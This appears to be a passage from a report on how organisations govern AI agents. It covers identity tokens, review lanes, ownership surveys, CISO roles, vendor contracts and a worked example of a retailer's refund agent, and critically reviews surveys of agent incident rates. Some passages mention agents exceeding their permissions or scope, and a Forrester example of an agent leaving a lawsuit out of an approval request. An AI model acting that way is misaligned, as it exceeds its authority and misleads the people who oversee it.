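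Uber's engineers describe an identity system for AI agents in Mathew, Borole and Huang (2026), *Solving the Identity Crisis for AI Agents*. In their example, an on-call engineer asks an agent to deal with an alarm. That agent passes the problem to an investigation agent, which finds that the alarm's threshold is wrong and asks a monitoring agent to propose a code change. Under the old system, the proposal would name the monitoring agent but not the engineer, so nobody could trace the change to the person whose request led to it.

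Each agent now needs a token, a digital pass, before it calls another agent or the gateway. A central service checks a registry to confirm that the agent belongs on the machine it is running on. It then issues a token that works for one destination and expires within minutes. The token lists everyone involved so far, starting with the engineer, and the gateway can use the whole list to decide whether to allow the call.

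Thousands of Uber's agents use the system, which issues 99% of tokens in less than 40 milliseconds. That figure isn't comparable with FinCo's six months, because it measures only the time that software takes to check an agent's identity. People still have to decide what the agent should be able to do, and that may take days.

A platform protects only the agents that use it. Teams at Uber had built several agents before the identity system existed, and Mathew and colleagues were still moving older connections onto it in May 2026. They made the secure route the easiest one for developers by building the token exchange into the standard software. A shared platform also makes mistakes more widespread, since a wrong rule in Uber's gateway could affect every agent in the company, whereas a team's mistake used to affect only that team's agents.

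### Banks and technology firms that combine the arrangements

The bank BNY uses both committees and a platform. In a customer story published by its supplier, OpenAI (2025), BNY describes one board that reviews how a project will use data, another that reconsiders projects before release, and a senior council for high-impact or novel cases. Employees build agents on an internal platform called Eliza, which applies standard permissions and approval steps.

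At the time, 20,000 employees were building agents, and about 125 AI tools were in production. Forrester's *BNY Built Its Digital Workforce Backward* later put the number of production tools at more than 160. Eliza originally kept employees' agents private, then let certain teams share theirs with up to ten colleagues. These restrictions limit how far an unreviewed agent can spread, so the boards can presumably spend most of their time on the tools that many people will use.

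BNY's deputy general counsel says good governance has let the bank move much faster. The 75% cut in legal review time advertised in the same story refers to a tool for reading supplier contracts, so it doesn't show how quickly BNY approves an agent.

Microsoft has too many agents for a committee to review each one. Redmond Channel Partner's *Microsoft Puts Agent 365 to Work* (2026) reports that the company has hundreds of thousands of agents and a central registry of their owners and uses. Reviewing 200,000 agents for ten minutes each would take more than 33,000 hours.

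The company's IT department therefore sorts agents into four lanes, according to a presentation by Microsoft (2026). It approves green agents automatically, lets people publish yellow ones during review, and holds amber ones until reviewers approve them. Red agents need a special exception. The rating depends on factors such as what data an agent can reach, whether it can change anything, and how independently it works.

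Microsoft's *Empowering employees and protecting your organization through agent governance* gives examples of how much review different agents need. An agent that only looks up documents its creator can already read needs no review. A custom agent that an employee wants to put in the company-wide catalogue needs reviews for security, privacy, accessibility and responsible AI. One agent that answers human resources questions also went to European works councils, which represent employees, because it could access personal information.

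An agent in the yellow lane can cause harm before its review ends, a risk the organisation accepts for the sake of speed. That seems reasonable for an agent that can only read harmless documents, but it would be a mistake for the refund agent, since the retailer might not get the money back.

Microsoft had trouble working out which of its own staff needed to be involved. It began with five part-time administrators who met weekly. A later version of its chart, under a heading about what the department had missed, adds notes to the entries for the administrators responsible for mailboxes, files and laptops. Agents can have mailboxes and files, and employees can build agents on their laptops. The team now includes two full-time AI administrators.

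| Arrangement | Speed | Typical failure | Documented user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Committee approves each agent | Weeks or months | Proposals wait in a queue, and some teams stop submitting them | FinCo |
| Business units govern their own | Up to each unit | Teams repeat mistakes that nobody can fix centrally | Australian government agencies; Uber before its gateway |
| Platform team builds shared controls | Almost immediate within limits already set | Some agents run outside the platform, and one wrong rule affects many agents | Uber |

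According to MIT Sloan, the CISR researchers describe a "ceiling", above which governance creates bottlenecks, and a "floor", below which it leaves the organisation too exposed. FinCo was above the ceiling and Uber's old arrangement was probably below the floor, but these cases don't show which arrangement prevents the most harm. The favourable accounts of Uber, BNY and Microsoft come from the companies themselves or from businesses they work with, and none compares incidents before and after the change.

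A retailer with one refund agent doesn't need a platform team. Four people could agree on its limits in an afternoon, as long as one of them can build those limits into the payment system.

### What surveys say about ownership

The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, surveyed 228 IT and security professionals in January 2026. Aembit, which sells access management for agents, paid for the survey and helped write the questions (Cloud Security Alliance, *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human*). *Identity and Access Gaps in the Age of Autonomous AI* (Baron, 2026) reports who decides how agents get access, and Help Net Security's *Who owns AI agent access?* gives respondents' answers on who is responsible when an agent does something unintended.

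| Team | Mainly decides agents' access | Responsible for an unintended action |
|---|---|---|
| Security | 28% | 28%, together with IT |
| IT | 19% | Counted with security |
| Development or engineering | 21% | 25% |
| Identity and access team | 9% | No separate figure |
| Business or product owners | No separate figure | 18% |
| No clear owner, or unsure | 9% | 15% |

Baron presents the access figures under the heading that no single team owns the problem. This is true across the industry, but it doesn't mean that ownership is divided inside each organisation. Only 9% said they had no clear owner. Engineering may decide at one company and security at another, and both companies may have a clear arrangement. Strata Identity (2026), another vendor, similarly describes ownership as fragmented because 39% of organisations put it with security, 32% with IT and 13% with AI teams.

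The two columns show that security or IT decides access at 47% of the organisations but is responsible for unintended actions at only 28%. If the same people answered both questions, then in at least 19% of organisations security or IT controls the agent's access while someone else, or nobody in particular, is responsible for what it does. That may be fine if the business owner can get the access reduced quickly. If not, the owner is in the same position as the approver who is blamed for orders they had no time to read.

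The survey covered only people who worked in IT and security. Business managers might have reported a different split, because people often disagree about who is responsible for a shared system.

### What CISOs must do and what they may decide

Okta, which sells identity products, surveyed 306 CISOs and other senior security executives for its *Global CISO Insights 2026* (2026). Only 45% were confident that they could authorise what individual agents do. At 20% of the organisations, the team that deployed an agent managed it ad hoc. A CISO at one of these organisations may have to respond to an attack on an agent whose permissions they had no say in.

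31% of respondents felt fully aligned with their senior executives and board on how much AI risk to accept. The other 69% didn't necessarily disagree seriously, since full alignment is a high standard. Okta emphasises the lower US figure of 12%, but that represents only about five people, because Americans made up 14.1% of the sample, or about 43 respondents.

Deloitte surveyed 662 senior technology leaders at organisations with at least $1 billion in revenue. The share with a CISO rose from 31% in 2023 to 49% in 2026. Deloitte argues that the job now depends on decisions the CISO doesn't own, and that the CISO should define security controls and escalation rules "without becoming the default owner of the business outcome".

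This is sensible, but it requires other people to make their decisions. A security chief at a large Japanese financial group told Deloitte that in many organisations nobody has clearly defined how much cyber risk is acceptable. If the retailer's board hasn't decided how much fraud it will tolerate, its CISO has no good basis for judging whether a £200 limit is too high. A CISO who guesses is making a business decision that nobody assigned to them.

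Lawyers and risk staff may also join the discussion too late. Only 11% of the leaders in Deloitte's survey called legal, compliance and risk functions critical to achieving their objectives. The other 89% may still consult them, but a technology chief who sees the lawyers as marginal probably won't invite them to the first meeting about an agent.

Elsayed and Jones interviewed ten governance practitioners and experts and surveyed 370 executives. Both work for Credo AI, which sells governance software, and they thank its experts for their help, so some interviewees may have been colleagues. Practitioners feared that agents would keep giving themselves tasks and have no clear owner to switch them off. Nearly all wanted to begin with an inventory of agents and their owners.

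An inventory goes out of date when people change jobs. Microsoft generally requires each agent to have two owners, one of them a full-time employee, but doesn't enforce this for the simplest agents. It also gives the example of an automatic process that tells managers and co-sponsors when an agent's owner leaves the company. Without something like this, the retailer's inventory could still list someone who left in March as the owner of its refund agent.

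### When the retailer buys its agent

In *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents*, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for companies that develop advanced AI, divides responsibility for agents among five groups. The Forum expects model developers to anticipate how others will use their models and keep improving defences against prompt injection. Deployers, who offer an agent to users, should isolate it, restrict its access, watch for unusual behaviour and keep logs where appropriate. The other groups are the suppliers of tools and surrounding software, the outside businesses that agents deal with, and the users who give agents their permissions.

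The retailer is both a deployer, because it offers the agent to its customers, and a user, because it bought the agent and decided what to let it do. The vendor may have bought the underlying model from a third company, so a single wrongful refund could involve several suppliers.

The Frontier Model Forum argues that each group should get guidance on the parts it directly controls. Its members have an interest in spreading responsibility beyond the developer, but the principle is sound. The retailer can't retrain the model to resist hidden instructions, and the model's developer can't see that the retailer has given the agent access to every customer's account.

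A buyer may be unable to inspect most of a closed agent. According to Forrester's *Does Your 'Agent Governance' End Up Governing Everything But The Agent Itself?*, the buyer doesn't control the agent's code, prompts, tests or reasoning design. The vendor describes what the agent can do and makes some claims about how it behaves, but provides no evidence of how it produces that behaviour. The buyer may also be unable to see the agent's plan for a task. For example, a retailer might see that a refund went out but be unable to tell whether the agent had looked at the eligibility rules.

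The retailer can still put the £200 limit in its own payment software, where a change to the vendor's model won't remove it. Forrester describes software that ties each payment to an invoice number and allows only one payment per invoice, which stops an agent from splitting a large payment into small ones. The retailer could allow one automatic refund per order. This check would work without any knowledge of the agent's reasoning, but a customer with two faulty items in one order would need a person's help.

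Human approval needs similar protection. In another of Forrester's examples, an agent asks a manager to approve a supplier and mentions its low price and fast delivery, but leaves out a lawsuit and a failed quality audit. The manager makes a reasonable decision based on incomplete facts. The refund agent could also leave out a customer's earlier refunds. The retailer can reduce this risk by having the approval screen take the refund history directly from company records, so the approver doesn't depend on the agent's summary.

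Some protections have to come from the contract. The retailer needs notice before the vendor changes the model or its instructions, a test copy so it can repeat its checks, access to the vendor's logs, and quick warning of any incident. A small retailer may lack the bargaining power to get all of these. It can then give the agent less access, or choose a vendor that offers more of these protections.

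### Who does what for the refund agent

The division below is one workable arrangement for the retailer. It gives each job to someone with the knowledge and authority to do it.

| Job | Who does it | If the retailer bought the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Set the £200 limit | Head of customer operations, within the loss the board will tolerate and after advice from risk and legal staff | No change |
| Code the limit | Platform engineers | They put it in the retailer's payment system |
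| Grant exceptions | A customer-service supervisor for one refund; the head of customer operations, with risk staff's agreement, for a higher limit | The approval screen uses the retailer's own records |
| Read alerts | On-call security staff, including at weekends | The vendor sends its alerts to the same staff |
| Stop the agent | On-call security staff or the head of customer operations, without asking anyone first | They revoke the agent's access to the retailer's systems and then call the vendor |
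| Report an incident | On-call staff tell the CISO, who informs the board; legal staff notify regulators and customers where the law requires it | The vendor must tell the retailer promptly |

More people can stop the agent than can restart it. If security staff stop it by mistake, employees have to handle refunds by hand for a few hours. If they hesitate during a real attack, the retailer may lose far more. The head of customer operations and the CISO should both have to agree to a restart, because the head of customer operations knows how much disruption the interruption is causing and the CISO should know whether the problem is fixed.

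Internal audit does none of these jobs, because it would then have to audit its own work. It can check that work by making a test refund of £201, triggering an alert on a Saturday, and asking the on-call staff to stop a test copy of the agent.

A small retailer may have no internal auditors and may have to give one person several of the jobs. Someone other than the engineer who coded the limit should still test it, because an engineer who has misunderstood the refund policy will probably make the same mistake in the test.

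## What surveys and studies of deploying organisations show

Companies seldom disclose who set an agent's limits or whether anyone has tested them, so outsiders rely mostly on interviews and surveys. For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 teams between April and November 2025. Fourteen had agents in full production, and six were running pilots with real users. The researchers also surveyed 306 people who build agents, and based their main results on the 86 whose systems were in production or pilot use.

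The interviewed teams put quality and correctness ahead of security. What security they had came mostly from restricting the agent. Six teams gave their agents read-only access. One of these agents diagnoses faults in live software, writes a bug report and proposes a plan, which an engineer then carries out. Three teams kept agents in a sandbox or simulation, and one put its own software between the agent and the production tools. Another gave each agent the same access as its user, but the agent could still get around the restrictions when tools and documents had conflicting permissions.

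Most teams also gave their agents little independence. In the survey, 68% of deployed agents took at most ten steps before a person intervened, and 16 of the 20 interviewed teams had fixed the sequence of tasks in advance. They did this mainly to make the agents reliable. Engineers may therefore build strong limits without pressure from security governance when those limits also make the agent work better. They have less reason to build controls that help only with security, such as a log the agent can't edit.

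For example, 69% of the systems in the survey retrieved confidential or sensitive data, but the interviewed teams dealt with privacy through contracts that bar model providers from training on that data. Such a contract wouldn't stop the retailer's refund agent from showing one customer's address to another customer.

Of the 29 builders who ranked their challenges, 38% put technical performance first and only one (3%) put transparency and governance first. With so few respondents, this is weak evidence that builders neglect governance. The survey's categories also don't cleanly separate governance from technical controls, since accountability came under governance, privacy under compliance, and defence against attackers under system integration.

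The sample overrepresents successful projects because it excludes teams that abandoned their agents, and many respondents were recruited through Berkeley events or the researchers' own contacts. Pan and colleagues didn't count incidents, so they can't say how much harm the restrictions prevented. A read-only agent can't delete a database, but the refund agent has to be able to pay people. It also deals with customers, as 40% of the surveyed agents did, while 52% served employees.

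Companies may have loosened these restrictions since. *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (Zorz, 2026) describes an October survey in which 70% of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers said they let AI take decisions and actions that would have required human approval a year earlier. Roughly three in ten would let an agent change a production environment without anyone checking its work. The two surveys asked different people different questions, so comparing them doesn't show how much has changed.

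### Incident rates from 47% to 88%

Surveys published in 2026 give widely different figures for how many organisations have had an incident involving an agent. Most of their funding came from companies that sell related products. The Cloud Security Alliance ran surveys for Zenity (*More Than Half of Organizations Experience AI Agent Scope Violations*, 2026) and Token Security (*82% of Enterprises Have Unknown AI Agents in Their Environments*, 2026), which both sell security for agents.

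The research firm Enterprise Management Associates (EMA) surveyed companies for the security vendor Cequence, and *65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope* (Mascellino, 2026) reports on the survey. Gravitee, which sells software for managing agents, published figures in February and again in November. CortexAI's *1.5 Million AI Agents Are Going Rogue* (2026) repeats the February figures, and DIGIT's *Half of firms report AI agent security incidents* (2026) covers the November ones.

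Two other vendors published their own results, FusionAuth in *New Research Reveals the More Confident Organizations Are in Their AI Security* (2026) and AvePoint in *The State of AI 2026* (2026). *87% say their AI controls need to work better* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports a larger survey, in which the research firm Vanson Bourne asked managers about approval and control.

| Reported by | Sponsor | Who answered | What they reported | Result |
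|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud Security Alliance, April | Zenity | 445 IT and security professionals | Security incident involving an agent in the past year | 47% |
| Cloud Security Alliance, April | Token Security | 418 IT and security professionals | At least one agent-related incident in the past year | 65% |
| CortexAI, February | Gravitee | 750 technology chiefs and vice-presidents | Confirmed or suspected agent security incident | 88% |
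| DIGIT, November | Gravitee | 900 senior technology leaders | Agent-related security or privacy incident in the past year | 52% |
| Mascellino, September | Cequence | 202 IT and security leaders | An agent acted outside its intended scope | 65% |
| FusionAuth, June | FusionAuth | 312 technology and security leaders | Confirmed incident related to AI and identity in the past year | 65% |
| AvePoint, June | AvePoint | 750 people responsible for data or AI | At least one security breach due to agents in the past year | 88% |
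| Zorz, October | Not named | 1,100 IT and security decision-makers | AI-related security issue or warning sign in the past year | About 75% |
| Pogorelec, November | Not named | 3,600 business decision-makers | Need for a better way to approve, monitor and control AI | 87% |

### What counts as an incident

EMA's survey and the one for Token Security both reported a figure of 65%, but they counted different things. According to TechInformed, 29% of EMA's respondents reported a measurable impact and 36% a near miss that someone caught before it did material harm, so near misses make up more than half of EMA's 65%. In the Token Security survey, nobody reported an incident without a material business impact. The most common effect was exposed data, at 61%. With agent incidents at 65% of companies, it is unlikely that every incident did harm, so respondents probably reported only those that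 had, or the questionnaire steered them towards naming an effect.

IT Brew's *Most organizations have agents acting outside of intended scope* misreports EMA's 29% as a share of the companies whose agents had acted out of scope, which would be only 19% of the whole sample. The 29% and 36% add up to 65%, the share of all respondents whose agents had acted out of scope, so both must be shares of the whole sample.

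In Gravitee's surveys, the share of respondents reporting a security incident involving AI agents fell from 88% in February to 52% in November. The February figure included suspected incidents, so the fall is not good evidence of a great improvement in security. The share of technology leaders who called their organisations very prepared for an incident also fell, from 47% in April to 29% in November. According to DIGIT, 58% of respondents to the November survey had revoked an agent's access during a live incident, which is more than the 52% who had experienced an incident in the past year. Perhaps some of the revocations happened more than a year earlier, or the 58% is a share of a smaller group.

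AvePoint uses both "breach" and "incident" for what appears to be the same 88%. Many security teams would call it an incident if an agent opened the wrong folder, but a breach only if someone got data they shouldn't have.

Vendors can also overstate survey results when they describe them. In the survey for Zenity, 53% of respondents said agents had exceeded their permissions, and 8% said agents never did. Zenity's chief executive then called such violations "routine for 9 in 10 organizations". That figure includes everyone outside the 8%, even respondents who gave neither answer.

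### Who answers, and who pays

Survey respondents can report only what they know about. In the Token Security survey, 82% had discovered previously unknown agents in the past year. In the Cloud Security Alliance survey that Aembit sponsored, 68% of organisations couldn't clearly distinguish an agent's activity from a person's. Someone at one of these organisations might attribute an agent's mistake to an employee, or an employee's mistake to an agent.

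The two surveys for Zenity and Token Security came from the same association, covered people in similar jobs and took place within about five months of each other, yet their incident rates differ by 18 percentage points. Random samples of this size would rarely differ that much by chance. These samples probably weren't random, and people who have just dealt with an incident may be more willing to answer a questionnaire about incidents.

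Both sponsors paid for their survey and helped write its questions, though the association's own staff analysed the answers. Osterman Research's *The State of AI 2026* (2026) states that AvePoint commissioned the work, although AvePoint says the findings are meant to be independent of any vendor. A sponsor can get a high number without falsifying anything by asking about "issues or warning signs" instead of losses.

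Large deployments also push the rates up. If each agent has the same independent chance *p* of an incident in a year, a company with *n* agents has

chance of at least one incident = 1 − (1 − *p*)*ⁿ*

If each agent independently had a 1% chance of causing an incident (an invented figure), a company with ten agents would have about a 10% chance of an incident, and one with 150 agents would have a 78% chance. In Gravitee's surveys, the share of organisations with more than 150 agents rose from 7% to 16% between April and November. The share of organisations with an incident could therefore rise even if no agent became more dangerous. Incidents per agent, or per thousand refunds, would be a fairer measure.

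### How better monitoring can make a company look worse

Surveys count only the incidents that somebody at the company noticed. In the invented example below, the companies with good monitoring also have tighter limits on their agents.

| 100 companies with | Had an incident | Chance of noticing it | Reported an incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good monitoring and tight limits | 30 | 90% | 27 |
| Poor monitoring and loose limits | 60 | 20% | 12 |

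The better-protected companies had half as many incidents as the others but reported more than twice as many, so a researcher who relied on the reported counts in the last column would wrongly conclude that monitoring and limits cause harm.

Something like this may explain why, in FusionAuth's data, the organisations most confident in their AI security were also the most likely to have had a confirmed incident. The share was 84% among the "extremely confident", 64% among the "very confident" and 17% among the "not so confident". FusionAuth's chief executive, Brian Bell, thinks confidence reflects how fast companies deploy AI and how much governance they do, "not actual protection", which is close to Wilson's complaint about the checklist trap. But FusionAuth concedes that the less confident organisations may see less of what is happening.

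That would be the whole explanation only if the most confident companies were about five times as likely to notice an incident as the least confident. That seems a lot, and the most confident companies also use AI more widely, so some of the difference is probably real. FusionAuth doesn't say how many of its 312 respondents were in the least confident group. If there were only a dozen or so, two or three answers would account for the 17%.

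AvePoint found the opposite pattern at the top of the confidence scale, where unauthorised access involving AI had affected 72% of "very confident" respondents and 62% of "extremely confident" ones. This fits poorly with AvePoint's suggestion that confidence may itself be a warning sign. The two surveys used different definitions, but together they give no good reason to think that confidence, or the policies behind it, makes a company less safe.

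Incidents can also lead organisations to add controls. In AvePoint's survey, 95.5% of organisations had taken some action over the past year in response to security concerns about agents, most often by adding human oversight. A company that added an approval gate in May because of an incident in March would report both in a June survey. According to DIGIT, financial firms had comparatively strong controls and the highest incident rate of any sector, at 66%. Incidents may have prompted those controls, but these firms may also have more agents, attract more attackers or keep better records.

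FusionAuth also reports incidents at 83% of organisations that share a cloud identity service with other customers, compared with 38% of those that run their own. A shared service could well spread the damage from one stolen credential. But companies that rent such a service may also adopt AI faster, and FusionAuth sells identity software that customers can host themselves. A convincing comparison would match companies with similar numbers of agents.

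### Do companies have more policies than controls?

If paperwork crowds out engineering, many companies would have policies without the controls to enforce them. Some surveys fit this pattern. Christopher Steffen, who wrote EMA's report, said most organisations had policies and the gap was "between what's written down and what's enforced". In Cequence Security's *94% of Enterprises Trust Their AI Agents Aren't Over-Provisioned*, 94% of enterprises were confident that their agents had no excess access, but just 33% limited agents to the access they needed.

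The Token Security survey shows a similar gap. Of the organisations surveyed, 66% had clear boundaries for agents, but only 11% automatically blocked an agent that exceeded its scope. Another 38% required a person's approval, which can also stop the action. The 24% that required just a log entry could only investigate afterwards.

Other companies seem to lack the policies too. Only 31% of respondents in the Zenity survey had formally adopted a policy for agents. Emerging Europe's *Policy without control* (2026) reports that in IBM's annual study of data breaches, 35% of organisations had no AI governance policy and 33% were still drafting one. That leaves 32% with a policy, fewer than the 40% that used access controls on AI models and data. Some of the disagreement must come from the samples, since EMA surveyed only companies with at least 1,000 employees that were deploying or evaluating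 agents. None of these percentages shows whether engineers lost time to governance work.

EMA's report calls excess access "the direct mechanism" behind its 65% rate, according to IT Brew. Least privilege should reduce out-of-scope actions, as the experiments with scoped credentials suggest, but the survey percentages EMA cites can't establish that it does. EMA would need to compare the roughly 66 companies that used least privilege with the other 136. If agents went out of scope equally often in both groups, excess access would be a poor explanation.

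Answers about oversight depend just as much on wording. In the October survey, 84% said they could see how AI systems reach data and other systems, but only 49% said they could see and audit every action an agent took. When respondents chose their two main controls, about a quarter picked defining exactly what an agent may do, making it the least chosen option. Because they could pick only two, some of the others may well have defined this too but relied more on other controls.

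In Gravitee's November results, only 6% of organisations could revoke a rogue agent's access within an hour, and only 17% gave every agent its own identity. Gravitee's chief executive said the problem was accountability, "not a technology gap", but fixing either shortfall requires software as well as someone responsible for it.

### Access controls in IBM's breach data

IBM's study comes closer to connecting a particular control with harm. The Ponemon Institute studied 602 organisations that had data breaches between March 2025 and February 2026, and IBM sponsored and analysed the research. *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (IBM, 2026) reports that about one in five had a breach of an AI model or application, and that 92% of those lacked proper access controls for AI. The previous year's figures were 13% and 97% (IBM, 2025).

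Interpreting the 92% requires knowing how common access controls were in the whole sample. If 92% of all the companies had lacked them, the figure would show no connection. But 40% of the companies used them, which allows a rough estimate of the connection.

| Companies in IBM's sample (estimated) | Number | With an AI breach | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used access controls for AI | 240 | 10 | 4% |
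| Did not | 360 | 110 | 31% |

This association is much stronger than any in the other surveys, and it favours a technical control, but it is probably overstated. The 92% lacked "proper" access controls, while the 40% may include companies whose controls were poor, so a company could belong to both groups. People whose AI has just been breached are also likely to judge their controls harshly. Companies that control access to AI may also be better at security in general.

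The sample also includes only companies that had suffered a breach of some kind, so it leaves out any whose controls had prevented every breach. The comparison therefore can't show how much access controls would reduce the risk for a company chosen at random. It covers attacks on AI systems, often through connected software or badly configured cloud services, and doesn't measure agents' own mistakes, such as misreading a refund policy. Access controls very probably do prevent some of these attacks, but the main reason to believe this is how the controls work, and IBM's figures add modest support.

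IBM's data provide less evidence about governance. Security Management's *Threat Actors Embrace AI* (2026) reports that only 19% of organisations coordinated their governance and security teams, and that the share requiring IT approval before deployment fell from 45% to 38% in a year. ComplexDiscovery's *Policy Without Control* (2026) adds that five of the six governance controls measured in both years became less common. Breaches became more expensive over the same period, but the sample changes each year, and many other factors changed too.

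The headline of Kiteworks' *AI Governance Gaps Drive Record Breach Costs* (2026) presents the link between governance gaps and breach costs as causal. But the figure Kiteworks singles out as important, the 92%, concerns access controls, so if it supports either side, it supports the engineers' case for technical controls.

The cost figures have the same weakness. *92% of companies hit by AI security breaches lacked basic access controls* (Joos, 2026) reports that incidents involving AI cost $5.33 million on average, compared with $4.70 million for other incidents. Companies that used AI and automation in their security operations had breaches that cost about $1.9 million less. IBM, which sells such tools, says they "cut" the cost, but companies that can afford them may also have more security staff, who could have contained the breaches faster without them.

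Insurers' records could avoid some of these problems. An insurer can ask about a company's controls before any loss, so the company can't revise its answer after a breach, and a claim must include evidence of what the incident cost. But claims would miss losses too small to report and companies that insurers refused to cover. Controlled replications like ROGUE-AI's are better for testing a cause.

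### Faster approval and better control

Managers seem to regard speed and control as compatible. In Vanson Bourne's survey, 87% said AI projects needed faster authorisation, and 91% of those also wanted more effective approval, monitoring and control, so about 79% of all respondents wanted both. Pogorelec concludes that people who want faster sign-off don't trust the sign-off they have. A process can be slow and ineffective, as when a committee takes months to approve an agent but never tests its limits.

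Among companies that had deployed or expanded AI quickly, 46% reported security, privacy, regulatory or compliance problems, and 25% had lost track of what their AI was doing or of agents' permissions. Pogorelec gives no matching figures for companies that moved slowly, so these results don't show that slower deployment reduces such problems.

In AvePoint's survey, 86% of organisations had delayed deploying agents because of concerns about data security or data management, by an average of almost six months. FinCo's low-risk prototype waited as long for committees to approve it. But the surveyed organisations may have used the time to fix permissions and clean up their data, which is technical work.

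A survey by Apono, which sells access management, produced an even higher figure. 24x7's *Cybersecurity Concerns Slow AI Agent Adoption, Report Finds* reports that security and data concerns had slowed deployments, added review steps or reduced the scope of projects at 98% of organisations. Because the figure combines these responses, a company that quickly made its agent read-only would count the same as one that delayed deployment for six months.
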